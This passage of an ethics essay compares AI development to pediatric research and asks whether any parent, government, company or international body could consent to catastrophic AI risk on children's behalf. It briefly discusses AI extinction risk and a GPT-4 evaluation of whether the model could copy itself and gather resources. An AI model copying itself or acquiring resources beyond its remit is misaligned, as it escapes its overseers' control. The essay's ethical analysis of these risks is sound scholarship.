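Another defence of research appeals to the interests of children as a group. *Non-beneficial pediatric research* (Piasecki, Waligora and Dranseika, 2014) traces this argument through official reports. The Council of Europe reasoned that banning research with people who cannot consent would deprive them of medical progress. The US national commission thought a ban on research with children would be unjust, because adults would benefit from progress and children would not.

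Piasecki and colleagues accept such research but deny that it serves the interests of the participants, who bear the risk while future patients benefit. They call this a justifiable form of exploitation. They would therefore drop the requirement that research be in each participant's best interests, and require only that it not expose anyone to serious risk. AI looks better than research in this respect because the children at risk could also be the ones who benefit, so exposing them would not have to count as exploitation.

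The group argument becomes stronger if it compares policies instead of single studies. Suppose that in some country one child in 100 takes part in a study with a one in 100,000 chance of killing her, and the resulting medicines save one child in 10,000. Before anyone knows which children will take part, allowing research gives each child a one in 10,000 chance of being saved and a one in ten million chance of being killed by a study. Every child, including any who later dies in a study, has reason to prefer this policy to a ban.

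Even for research, the argument has gaps. Studies mostly help future children, and children now benefit from past studies whether or not they take part in new ones. The argument also doesn't explain why the risk must be low, so defenders of the policy need another reason for a ceiling. If each study were 100 times as dangerous, the policy would still save ten children for every one it killed, but most people would object to giving a few children a one in 1,000 chance of death to benefit the rest.

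The argument can hold even when the harm could kill the whole group that is meant to benefit. As with the dam and the contaminated medicine, it makes no difference to any one child whether others die with her. If AI had a one in ten million chance of killing everyone and a one in 10,000 chance of saving each child's life, allowing it would be in every child's interest, just as in research. Bostrom notes that his probability of extinction could equally stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Counted this way, a 10% chance that every child dies is no worse than the certain death of one child in ten.

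The Council of Europe and the national commission justified research by its benefits to children as a group. If one child in ten dies, the other nine can still benefit, but if all of them die, nobody is left whose gain could justify the loss. Binik describes a trial with 255 children that tested whether cooling the body helps after a severe brain injury, as it had in rodents. Cooling did not help and may have increased deaths, but later patients could avoid it. Allowing research is good for children partly because its failures are small and people learn from them. Allowing AI development would have the same advantage only as long as its failures fell short of catastrophe.

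The group also includes children not yet born, whom research policy is meant to help. Extinction would prevent their existence. Jecker and colleagues argue that people who never exist are not wronged by this, and if they are right, only living children count. The policy argument then depends on each living child's own prospects. It can still succeed if the risk is tiny, but at a risk of 1% or more it depends on how much she would gain and whether she could get the same benefit more safely.

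### The net risk that remains

The ceiling limits net risk, so it does not restrict a risk that is fully offset by a benefit to the same child. She does not lose on balance, and nobody endangers her only for other people's sake. If building superintelligence at a 1% risk were the only way to give her 30 more healthy years, a parent could arguably accept that risk on the same grounds as the risk of an operation. The argument from research is therefore too strong as it stands, because it rules out accepting the risk however much the child might gain.

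But in Wendler's method, net risk depends on the child's alternatives. In the illustration, a healthy child's life expectancy is 90 years with an immediate launch and 95.5 with a launch ten years later. Launching immediately would shorten her expected life by 5.5 years, which is as bad for her as a 5.8% chance of dying at once. No review board would allow parents to accept that much risk for other people's benefit.

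How far this difference weakens the argument therefore depends mainly on whether a safer path exists. If a slower path is impossible, or would be no safer, then AI is like the risky operation and the ceiling does not settle the matter. If ten years of work could halve the risk, a parent might accept superintelligence for a healthy child, but not the present hurry to build it.

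## No guardian makes the decision

Suppose that no safer path exists, and that superintelligence would lengthen a healthy six-year-old's life by enough to justify the risk. Even if a medical study offered her the same benefit at the same risk, it would normally need a parent's permission as well as a board's approval to enroll her. Anyone who uses the direct-benefit rule to defend AI development therefore has to explain who gave permission for her to be exposed to the risk.

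### What a guardian does

HHS defines a guardian as someone whom state or local law authorises to consent to a child's general medical care. In most studies a parent fills this role. In the asthma trial, a father hears about the risks and alternatives, decides whether his son takes part, watches for problems the investigator may miss, such as wheezing at night, and can withdraw him.

Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, discuss whether chatbots could help families understand treatments. They note that a parent lacks the first-person knowledge that gives adult patients authority over their own care, but can observe and interpret what a child needs. In the UK, court rulings such as *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) require doctors to explain benefits, risks and alternatives so that the parent can make an informed decision.

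A parent who enrolls a child in research is told the risks, can watch for harm, and can refuse or withdraw the child. No one fills this role for a six-year-old in Peru who is exposed to AI risk. Her parents can read about AI in a newspaper, but no company has to tell them the risks before it trains a model. They could notice a symptom such as a wheeze, but exposure to the risk of an AI catastrophe causes no visible change in a child, and the people best placed to notice a warning sign work for the companies. Her parents also can't refuse or withdraw her, because no family can avoid the risk.

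Some parents sign research consent forms they haven't understood. But a father who signed without reading can still take his son out of the study if the boy gets worse, and the investigator has to let him.

### How far a parent's authority goes

Even if every AI company asked every parent for permission, that permission would have limits. The best-known American statement of these limits is in the Supreme Court's 1944 decision in *Prince v. Massachusetts*. Massachusetts had convicted Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, under its child labour laws for letting Betty Simmons, her nine-year-old niece and ward, offer religious magazines to passers-by in the evening. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote that parents may be free to become martyrs themselves, but not to "make martyrs of their children" before the children are old enough to choose.

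The case is a weak precedent for AI because Betty faced late evenings and the attention of strangers, not death, and the Court was deciding whether a state may restrict a guardian, not how much risk a guardian may accept. Rutledge's reasoning applies more directly. If a guardian holds certain choices in trust until the child can make them, she shouldn't take those choices away first. Extinction would prevent every child from growing up to make her own choices, whereas almost every child who gives blood for research will grow up to make them.

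The ruling also limits guardians by confirming that government has wide power over children, so anyone who cites it to show that parents can't accept the risk from AI must still explain why the state couldn't accept it instead.

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, describes parental authority as a form of help. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' duty to guide a child in exercising her own rights, in a way that fits her "evolving capacities". Varadan (2022), in *Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child*, applies this to medical research that offers the child no direct benefit. Varadan concludes that Article 5 limits a parent's authority, ties that authority to the child's enjoyment of her rights, and calls for parent and child to work out the decision together.

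One of those rights is the right to life. A parent who accepted a substantial chance of her daughter's death, for no benefit to the girl, could hardly claim to be helping her exercise that right. When the girl could also benefit, Article 5 gives less guidance, because it sets no limit on risk.

Article 5 is more useful for older children. According to Varadan, international guidelines from 2016 require researchers to involve children in discussions as their capacities allow. The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki doesn't explicitly require this, but it makes a child's refusal decisive. A sixteen-year-old may understand the risk from AI as well as her mother does. By either standard, she should have some say in whether to accept it. Yet nobody has asked her, and in most countries she can't vote.

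Varadan also shows that proxy consent has lacked a settled justification from the start. The Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, required each subject's own voluntary consent, and critics feared that it would make research on children impossible. The Declaration of Helsinki introduced consent by proxy in 1964 without explaining what gave a proxy the moral authority to volunteer a child, and ethicists still disagree about it. This history is a reason to be wary of the whole analogy with research, but it doesn't support giving any proxy wider powers than a parent's.

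### When no suitable parent is available

Some children have no parent who can be trusted to decide. Suppose researchers want to interview teenagers who have run away from violent homes. Asking a violent father for permission would not protect his daughter and might put her in danger. Section 46.408(c) of the HHS rules lets a review board waive parental permission in such cases, but only if the board substitutes "an appropriate mechanism" for protecting the children. The right mechanism depends on the study's purpose, its risks and benefits, and the children's age, maturity and condition. For the runaways, it might be a social worker with no connection to the study who sits in on the interviews.

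Section 46.409 covers wards, children in the legal care of the state or another institution. The guardian's agreement is not enough for the two riskiest categories of study, those that exceed minimal risk without direct benefit or that need the Secretary's approval. Each ward in these studies must also have an advocate with suitable experience who agrees to act in the child's best interests for as long as the study lasts. The advocate may have no other tie to the research, the investigators or the organisation that acts as guardian, and may serve several children. These studies may include wards only if they concern the children's situation as wards or take place in a setting, such as a school, where most of the children taking part are not wards.

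Even in emergency research, investigators must look for someone who can speak for the patient. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* requires them to estimate how long treatment can wait and still work, and to commit to trying to reach the patient's legal representative in that time. If they reach the representative, they should ask for consent where feasible. If no representative is available, they must try to find another family member and ask whether he or she objects. An independent committee monitors the data. As soon as possible, somebody must tell the patient or the family what happened and that the patient can leave the study.

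The general waiver is the main case in which a board may drop the requirement for a guardian's permission without replacing it, and it covers only minimal-risk research. Above that level, the rules call for someone else to do at least part of a guardian's job.

This suggests that permission matters mostly as a protection. If it mattered only because parents have a right to decide about their children, bringing in a stranger when the parents are unfit would make little sense, since the stranger has no such right. It seems important that someone with no stake in the study is on the child's side. Children exposed to the risk from AI don't have even the protection that research rules give to a child with no family.

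A defender of AI could reply that if a stranger can serve as a ward's advocate, a government agency that reviews AI models might fill a similar role. Such an agency could be a great improvement. To resemble the ward's advocate, though, it would have to be independent of the companies and of any part of government that wants the technology, and act for children instead of balancing their interests against everyone else's. In research, appointing an advocate also adds a safeguard without raising the limit on risk.

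### Parents acting together

A mother who leaves her son with a babysitter lends the babysitter some of her authority. The babysitter can decide when he goes to bed but can't enrol him in a dangerous study, because the mother couldn't do that herself.

The same problem arises if all parents act together. Suppose a school has 300 pupils, each with one parent who decides, and the head proposes an outing with a one in 100 chance of killing each child. Even if all 300 parents agree, each has agreed only for her own child, and 300 agreements to an excessive risk are no better than one. If the risk were small and 290 agreed, they would still have no authority over the other ten children. The school could leave those ten behind, but there is no way to exempt particular children from the risk of an AI catastrophe.

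Of the possible guardians, parents have the interests closest to their children's. They usually love their children, and a catastrophe would kill both. But their interests aren't identical, because a parent of 45 has fewer years to lose than a child and more reason to hurry AI development. Sharing the danger also doesn't give parents the authority to accept it for their children. For example, a man isn't entitled to carry his daughter across a frozen lake at great risk to her life just because he is risking his own.

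### The state

A government's power over children doesn't come from their parents. Courts can order a blood transfusion that parents have refused, and in England, as Allen and colleagues explain, the High Court can decide about serious treatment when a family and its doctors disagree. So the argument from research depends on a false premise, at least as a general claim about law, that no proxy has more authority than a parent.

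Courts normally override parents only to protect a child from danger. A judge can order a transfusion for a sick girl over her parents' objection, but can't order her healthy sister to give lung tissue for research if the parents refuse. If the state's authority over children existed only to protect them, no one could use it to expose them to a risk.

Governments do, however, expose children to risks for other people's benefit, and parents have no veto. Suppose a country raises its speed limit, and two more children in every million die on the roads each year as a result. Drivers save time, and the children get little in return. Many people would call this a bad law, but few would say the government had no authority to pass it. The state can therefore permit a small net risk to children without asking each family.

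The size of the risk still matters. Over an 18-year childhood, the higher speed limit would add a risk of about one in 28,000. A 1% chance of catastrophe is about 280 times as large.

Governments have taken much larger gambles without asking parents. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade to stop the Soviet Union from sending more missiles to Cuba. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the chance of war between one in three and even. But Kennedy could argue that the blockade was necessary, because leaving the missiles alone was dangerous too and every other option was worse. That defence doesn't depend on his having agreed to the risk on behalf of Cuban or Soviet children. A government might defend AI development in the same way if it could show that stopping was at least as dangerous.

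No single state can act for all the children at risk. About 73 million of the world's 2.4 billion children, or 3%, live in the United States, and the American government has no authority to accept a risk for the girl in Peru.

Governments also have a conflict of interest, since they want tax revenue from AI companies and a military lead over their rivals. The rule on wards reflects a similar worry on a smaller scale. It requires an outside advocate for a ward in the riskiest studies, even when the state has legal custody of the child and nothing obvious to gain from the study.

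### Legislatures and collective consent

Häggström thinks that AI companies need collective consent, which a group gives through a shared procedure such as a vote. A legislature is the obvious body to give it. Its authority comes from the voters, including parents, but it doesn't need each voter's permission for each decision. A voter who opposed a tax must still pay it if it passes. If collective consent works the same way, it avoids the problem of the ten families who said no.

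A vote can bind the people who lost partly because they had a chance to win, and children have no such chance. In the 1980s the demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children. This would make politicians pay more attention to families, but parents would still be the ones voting, and they may have their own reasons to want AI developed quickly.

Laws bind children even though they can't vote. A seven-year-old has to go to school because of a statute passed before she was born. This is tolerable partly because she can vote to change the statute when she grows up. She could also help undo many of an earlier parliament's mistakes, by raising taxes to pay off its debts or closing its power stations. A vote to accept a risk of extinction is different because, if the catastrophe happens, the children who had no vote will never get one.

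Even for adults, a vote can't make everything permissible. If 90% of a town voted to draw lots and kill one resident in a hundred, the vote wouldn't justify the killings, even if the survivors became rich. The comparison exaggerates, because an AI catastrophe would be an accident, not a planned killing. But it shows that a fair procedure isn't always enough, and it seems plausible that a legislature also lacks the authority to impose a net risk of 1% on every child.

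No legislature has voted on whether to accept the risk for children. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation had "stirred countless members of Congress to call for new AI regulations", and that AI companies' worst fear was that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. These calls show that politicians have noticed the risk, but members who oppose the present pace haven't accepted it on anyone's behalf, and Congress as a whole hasn't made a decision.

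### International bodies

Only an international body could cover every child. Its authority would come from the governments that created it, so it hardly matters whether parents could have passed on that authority. Each government could contribute only the authority it had over its own population. If no parliament can accept a 1% net risk for its own children, then 190 governments signing a treaty can't accept it for everyone's.

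If an international body made this decision for children, its interests would depend on who controlled it. The UN Security Council, for example, gives a veto to the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based. The committee of independent experts that monitors how governments carry out the Convention on the Rights of the Child probably has less of a conflict of interest. It reviews reports and makes recommendations, but has no power to license or stop a technology.

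Governments need less authority to sign a treaty that prevents a risk than one that accepts a risk. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese AI experts together at the US Capitol. According to an opinion piece on Common Dreams, he called for common safety standards and progress towards a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence. Governments that signed such a treaty wouldn't be volunteering any child for anything. They might deprive some children of a cure, and that loss is a reason to draft the treaty narrowly. But research rules also give a parent more power to refuse a child's enrollment than to agree to it.

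### The developers

In practice, the companies that build AI decide how much risk children face. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* explains why the company is building the technology despite its dangers. OpenAI expects it to lead to a much better world, with improvements in areas such as education and creative work. The company also believes that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the rewards are so large and the cost of building the technology falls every year.

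Any investigator could justify a study by the prospect of a better world, but in research the investigator has to persuade a board and then a parent that this reason is good enough. If stopping is as hard as OpenAI believes, the company might have a defence of necessity like Kennedy's. But OpenAI is judging its own case. It is one of the firms whose competition makes stopping hard, and it earns money if it decides to continue.

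A developer's own interest would be enough to disqualify it as a proxy under the rules that keep interested people off review boards and out of the advocate's role. Parents could not have passed on any authority to the companies either, since most have never dealt with them and those who have were buying a product. Even a sincere investigator who loves her own children can't sign the permission form for someone else's. The same limit applies to the companies' staff, who would also die in a catastrophe and many of whom have children. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's warning as either a public relations blunder or a calculated use of fear as marketing, though it may have been sincere.

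Sam Altman once seemed to recognise the problem. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he weren't involved himself, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI's board now consists mainly of current and former executives, and accuses Altman of having lied, though he may only have dropped the plan. His question is still a good one. An elected board would have been a better proxy than the present one, although children couldn't have voted for it either.

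Truthdig also gives the hypothetical example of a fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely intervene before anyone asked whether the public had consented. The example helps to separate two failures with AI, which are that companies have no standing to accept the risk for others and that the state has neglected its ordinary duty to protect them. A government could correct the second failure without claiming any authority to accept the risk on children's behalf.

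### Whether using AI counts as consent

Another reply is that people have already consented by using AI products. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, most of them voluntarily.

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that someone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that this was like saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, even though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

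A teacher who pays for a chatbot to help her plan lessons is in a better position than Hume's passenger, because she can cancel her subscription. But cancelling would hardly change her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, so keeping it isn't evidence that she accepts that risk. She has agreed only to pay for a service. If her bank gambled with its depositors' money, her use of its cash machines would hardly show that she had agreed to the gamble, even though she could lose no more than her savings.

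Using an AI product contributes to the risk because subscriptions pay for training later models, so the teacher may share a little responsibility for what those models do. But being partly responsible for a risk is different from consenting to it, just as someone who buys petrol contributes to climate change without agreeing to have her house flooded.

Even if a teacher accepted the risk from AI for herself, she couldn't accept it for her pupils. A girl in Peru may be exposed to the risk without ever having used a chatbot. A ten-year-old in Ohio may use one every day for his homework, but that isn't assent, since he has probably never heard of the risk.

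### What has taken the place of a decision

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

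These conditions resemble the ones for research on children, with scientists in place of the review board and the public in place of parents. The Statement doesn't explain how anyone would measure public support, and the people whose support counted would presumably be mostly adults. But like the research rules, it puts the burden on the people who want to go ahead.

Polls are the closest thing to a measurement, and they show that many people are worried. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of the whole sample, left AI out of their top two.

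The headline's "don't care" is one explanation. Voters may also expect extinction only in the distant future, or not see what a vote could do about it. A parent who believes her children are in danger but worries more about the rent has neither agreed to the danger nor refused it in any way that has an effect.

Poll results also depend on the question. A later poll, cited by CNN in September, found that 64% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. A serious threat is less than extinction, which may explain much of the gap between 64% and 27%. When Capita surveyed American parents of children under 12 for *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025), 44% expected AI to reduce their family's long-term economic security and 19% expected it to increase it. None of these surveys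 asked parents whether they would accept a particular risk to their children in return for a particular benefit, as an investigator would have to.

The CNN report *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder reading the warnings about extinction while walking home from her children's school. Kinder, a former Brookings Institution researcher, knew a lot about how AI might affect jobs. In the Bulgarian version of the report, Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*, she says she reacted as a mother and felt real fear of something outside her control for the first time. Liz Black, a writer with a three-year-old son, says it feels as if a few companies are holding everyone hostage.

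A mother from North Carolina travelled to Washington with the campaign group Pause AI US. She showed staff of her representatives in Congress a photograph of her sixteen-year-old daughter, asked what they were doing about the threat from AI, and ended each meeting in tears. She had informed herself and was trying to refuse on her daughter's behalf, which is part of a guardian's job. In the asthma trial she could have refused by saying no to one investigator, but the staff she met couldn't have withdrawn her daughter from AI risk even if they had agreed with her.

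Parents don't all want the same thing. Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, told CNN that her organisation concentrates on harms that are already happening, and she worries more about education and mental health. David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wants to stop the development of more powerful and autonomous systems as soon as possible. A CNN poll reported by Vesti.bg found that majorities of Republican and Democratic voters thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. This is fairly clear support for regulation, but it leaves open how much risk regulators should allow.

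The government's main response has been a voluntary agreement. President Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on superintelligence on 29 September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Gizmodo reported that in early October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

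An outside auditor could do some of the monitoring a guardian would do, and might notice a danger that a company missed or ignored. But the accord is voluntary and the companies can abandon it, so nobody can use it to refuse on a child's behalf. A president and the heads of the companies signed it, and none of them could be an advocate for children under the rule on wards. Clayton's independence from the companies would help, but his main job is to serve American national security, and most of the children at risk aren't American.

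### How the missing guardian affects the argument

Under the test for relevant differences, the absence of a guardian strengthens the argument from research. The reasons for limiting the risk to a child still apply, and there is no guardian to agree even to a risk within the limit.

The lack of a guardian's decision, like the lack of an exit, adds little for someone who thinks that AI exposes every child to a 1% net risk. It matters more for someone who thinks that the benefits to each child outweigh the danger, and who can therefore argue that the exposure stays within the limit on net risk. Even when the benefits outweigh the danger, research requires someone acting for the child to agree, unless the risk is minimal or there is no time to find anyone. Nobody has agreed to AI risk on children's behalf.

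The argument needs a repair, because governments can permit some risks to children that no parent has agreed to. Its premise about proxies should be that no existing body has both authority over all the children at risk and independence from the people who want to build AI, and that no body, existing or new, could accept a large net risk on the children's behalf. Governments could make the first claim false by creating a suitable body, but the second is a moral judgement that a new institution wouldn't change.

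## What follows if no proxy can authorise the risk

Suppose the repaired argument is sound, and no parent, government or international body could accept a large net risk of AI catastrophe on children's behalf. It would be easy to conclude that AI companies must stop. But that conclusion runs together three claims:

1. No proxy can authorise exposing children to the risk.
2. Exposing children to the risk wrongs them.
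3. AI development must stop.

### From missing authority to a duty to stop

A man with a slight cold who sits next to a six-year-old on a bus exposes her to a small risk. Nobody has agreed to it for her, but he doesn't wrong her, because he doesn't need anyone's agreement. A surgeon would need someone's agreement to operate on her. The claim that no proxy can authorise the risk of catastrophe therefore doesn't show that AI companies wrong children unless exposing a child to that risk is more like surgery than like sitting next to her on a bus.

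An act can also wrong children for reasons that have nothing to do with proxies. If a factory dumps arsenic in a river, it wrongs the children who drink the water, and nobody would ask whether their parents could have agreed. Ekeli argues along these lines about future generations. People today can't know much about what their descendants will want, but they know those descendants will have the same basic physiological needs. Imposing a risk that threatens those needs can therefore be prima facie immoral, meaning wrong unless there is a strong enough reason for it. On this view, the claim that no proxy can authorise the risk only rules out the defence that a child's guardian agreed to it.

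Even if the exposure wrongs children, it doesn't follow that development must stop. A woman who breaks her neighbour's window without permission to reach a fire extinguisher may still be doing the right thing. Stopping may also be the wrong remedy. A lorry driver who speeds past a school should slow down, not give up driving. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual tasks. The paper questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. It argues that people therefore need a better reason to build AGI than the fact that they can, but that this doesn't entail a ban.

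Häggström concludes that the leading companies are acting impermissibly and should stop. He bases this mainly on his high estimate of the risk and the weakness of the companies' safety tests. This argument is more direct than the one about proxies, but it persuades only people who share his view of the risk.

### Does the argument prove too much?

A critic can object that if exposing a child to a risk without a proxy's authority always wronged her, we would have to give up cars and coal-fired power stations. No parent agrees to each car that passes her child's school. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation exposes every child in the world to some risk of nuclear war, including children in countries without nuclear weapons. If the argument implies that all of this is wrong, it is probably flawed.

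An example counts against the argument only if the exposure in it is acceptable, and people disagree about whether exposure to pollution or nuclear deterrence is. Someone who thinks AI companies wrong children may well think polluters do too. Defenders of deterrence usually say it makes war less likely than unilateral disarmament would, which is a reason for imposing the risk rather than a proxy's permission to impose it. Traffic is harder to dismiss, because hardly anyone thinks a careful driver wrongs the children she passes.

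The 1945 nuclear test looks like the closest precedent, since it went ahead before physicists had completely ruled out igniting the atmosphere. Häggström compares the physicists' report with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI released the model even though the report also concluded that the question needed further research.

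The Trinity test didn't ignite the atmosphere, but that doesn't show that the test was acceptable. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes an engineer who has to decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it. Without reinforcement, there is a 50% chance that the bridge will fall. She does nothing, and the bridge holds. Few people would say that she made the right decision.

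Expert calculations about new weapons can also be badly wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes the American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed people. That error was about the size of an explosion and not about whether air can burn, but it is still a reason to treat the 1945 test as a lucky gamble and not as a model.

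### Having children

Parents also expose a child to great risks by having her, since her life may turn out very badly. Antinatalists, who think it is morally wrong to have children, argue that nobody should impose great risks on people without their consent, and that a child cannot consent before she exists. If the argument about AI leads to antinatalism, most people will reject that argument.

In *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, Alexander Pruss (2026) argues against antinatalism by analogy with medical consent. People accept parents' consent to a child's medical treatment, he observes, so it seems reasonable to accept it for the risks of being born. An antinatalist could reject proxy consent altogether, but then doctors would have to let a child with a gangrenous leg die instead of amputating. She could also say that nobody can consent for someone who doesn't exist yet. Pruss replies that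 a couple could sign a form today agreeing to emergency amputations for all their present and future children.

Amputation, however, rescues a child who is already in danger, whereas conceiving a child creates someone who will face dangers. Pruss considers an antinatalist who says that proxy consent is enough for amputation only because the child would otherwise die in pain. He replies that amputation would still be permissible if the child were unconscious and would otherwise die painlessly. The child is still dying in this example, so the example doesn't test whether rescuing someone from danger differs from creating someone who will face it.

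Even if Pruss is right about parents, his argument doesn't help AI companies much. Nobody can give a child life without the risk that it will be a bad one, and most people are glad to be alive. But the six-year-old in Peru already exists, and she could go on living without being exposed to a risk from AI. Her parents didn't accept that risk for her by having her, any more than a couple who raise a child in a city with burglars have agreed to a burglary.

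### Risks that need nobody's authority

The simplest reply to the objection from traffic is that some risks are too small to need authorisation. In a variation on his taxi example, Häggström wouldn't object if the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of a fatal accident. He thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He also wouldn't worry about a new AI model if it had only a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of ending civilisation.

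It is harder to say how large a risk has to be before it needs authorisation. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* gives the example of a driver, for whom a one in ten chance of running over a pedestrian is unacceptable and a one in a billion chance is fine. According to Hansson, most proposed limits for a risk of death are one in 100,000 or one in a million, and few exceed one in 10,000. He adds that these are levels people accept, which may differ from the levels they should accept.

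Hansson also reports an objection by Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights. On the traditional view, stealing even a pin from someone violates her rights. If there is no minimum size for a harm, it seems arbitrary to set a minimum probability. Hansson's solution is that people have a right not to be exposed to any level of risk, but other considerations can override it. A driver therefore needs a reason to expose a child to even a one-in-a-million risk, which he would not need if so small a risk cancelled the child's right. He should still slow down near a school when he loses nothing by it.

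Small risks from many people also add up. If 1,000 factory owners each impose a one-in-a-million risk on a child, her total risk is about one in 1,000, although each owner could call their share negligible. A limit therefore protects her only if it applies to the total.

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion can accept the whole argument about proxies and still see nothing wrong with AI development. If the chance is 1%, the risk is 100 times the highest limit that Hansson mentions as at all common, and defenders of AI need a different reply.

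### Hansson's principle of fair risk-taking

Suppose traffic kills one child in 4,000 before she grows up. That is more than a negligible risk and well above the usual limits, yet most people think a society may allow cars. Hansson tests simpler rules to build up to a principle that explains why.

Hansson begins with the rule that people may impose a risk if a greater benefit outweighs it. The rule is too permissive because the benefit can go to someone else. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying once he has fixed the leak, or release the gas outside, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman causes 0.9 deaths on average instead of ten, but Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to treat one man so unfairly.

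If each risk had to benefit the person who bears it, the repairman would be safe, but nobody would be allowed to drive, since a driver's journey doesn't benefit the strangers he passes. So Hansson allows exchanges. For example, people accept risks from other drivers in return for being able to drive. The exchange can be indirect, as when someone is endangered by a factory whose products she never buys, but buys from another factory that endangers other people.

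This could still leave one class of people doing all the dangerous work for a tiny share of the gains. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement. His final principle permits exposing someone to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking" from which that person gains.

Under this principle, a child doesn't need a proxy to accept the risk from traffic, because she benefits from it. She can't drive yet, but lorries bring her food, an ambulance may one day save her life, and she can drive when she grows up. Pollution is harder to justify. If a child gets asthma from a steelworks whose owners and customers live far away, the principle may not justify the risk to her, even if the country as a whole is richer for it.

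Whether the principle permits AI risk depends first on what counts as the system. The fair comparison is between the system with the extra risk and the same system without it, which leads back to the question of whether AI development at the present pace leaves a child better off than a slower path would. A company could say that modern technology leaves her far better off than she would have been in the Stone Age, even after subtracting a 1% risk of extinction. By the same reasoning, a car manufacturer could leave the brakes off one model because cars in general do more good than harm.

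Fairness is another difficulty. Drivers impose roughly the same risk on one another, but a handful of companies impose the risk of an AI catastrophe on billions of people who can't impose a similar risk in return. Hansson's principle allows people to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so the companies could make up for this imbalance by sharing their gains. At present, their investors may gain a great deal while the girl in Peru may gain very little.

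Traffic deaths are also numerous and mostly independent, so a society can predict roughly how many there will be and check that the system still works to people's advantage. Hansson points out that a nuclear war doesn't average out, however good the other decisions are. Human extinction doesn't either. As with the dam, years without a disaster would be little evidence that the system still worked to a child's advantage.

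This doesn't rule out AI development in principle. Hansson's rule would permit it if the risk were small enough, the benefits reached the children who bear the risk, and no safer path offered them as much. But developers have to give a reason for exposing each particular child, and a net benefit to humanity isn't enough.

### The Faust parameter

Some people think a risk of a few percent is worth taking. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe she would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström describes the parameter more broadly, as the level of risk below which Aaronson sees no good reason to halt AI development.

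In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explains that the 2% was the risk he would accept, though some readers took it as an estimate of the danger. He separately estimated, also at about 2%, the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing with "extreme caution".

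Aaronson may accept a 2% chance of his own death in exchange for the solution to a great mathematical problem, but it is much less clear that he may accept that risk for a child. A six-year-old doesn't care whether anyone finds the true theory of quantum gravity, and no parent could enrol her in a study with a 2% chance of killing her so that she might learn it. The other reason to take the risk, that AI might save humanity, applies much better to a child. If AI removed as much danger from nuclear war and pandemics as it added, her chance of survival would be no worse, but someone would still have to show that a slower path couldn't remove the same dangers.

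A Faust parameter is also only one person's limit on acceptable risk. After Häggström criticised Bostrom's case for building superintelligence soon, someone replied that a 1% risk was worth taking for so large a gain and that 20% deserved serious consideration. Häggström answered that ordinary people "should be asked for permission before we set the world on fire". Whatever the right figure is, releasing a model because its risk is below one person's limit exposes people with lower limits, as well as young children, who have no limit of their own.

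Häggström's warning about accumulation applies even to people who accept a 2% risk, since 35 releases that each carried a separate risk of that size would leave humanity with less than an even chance of surviving. If the leading companies together released six such models a year, a child born today would have about an 11% chance of reaching her eighteenth birthday. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

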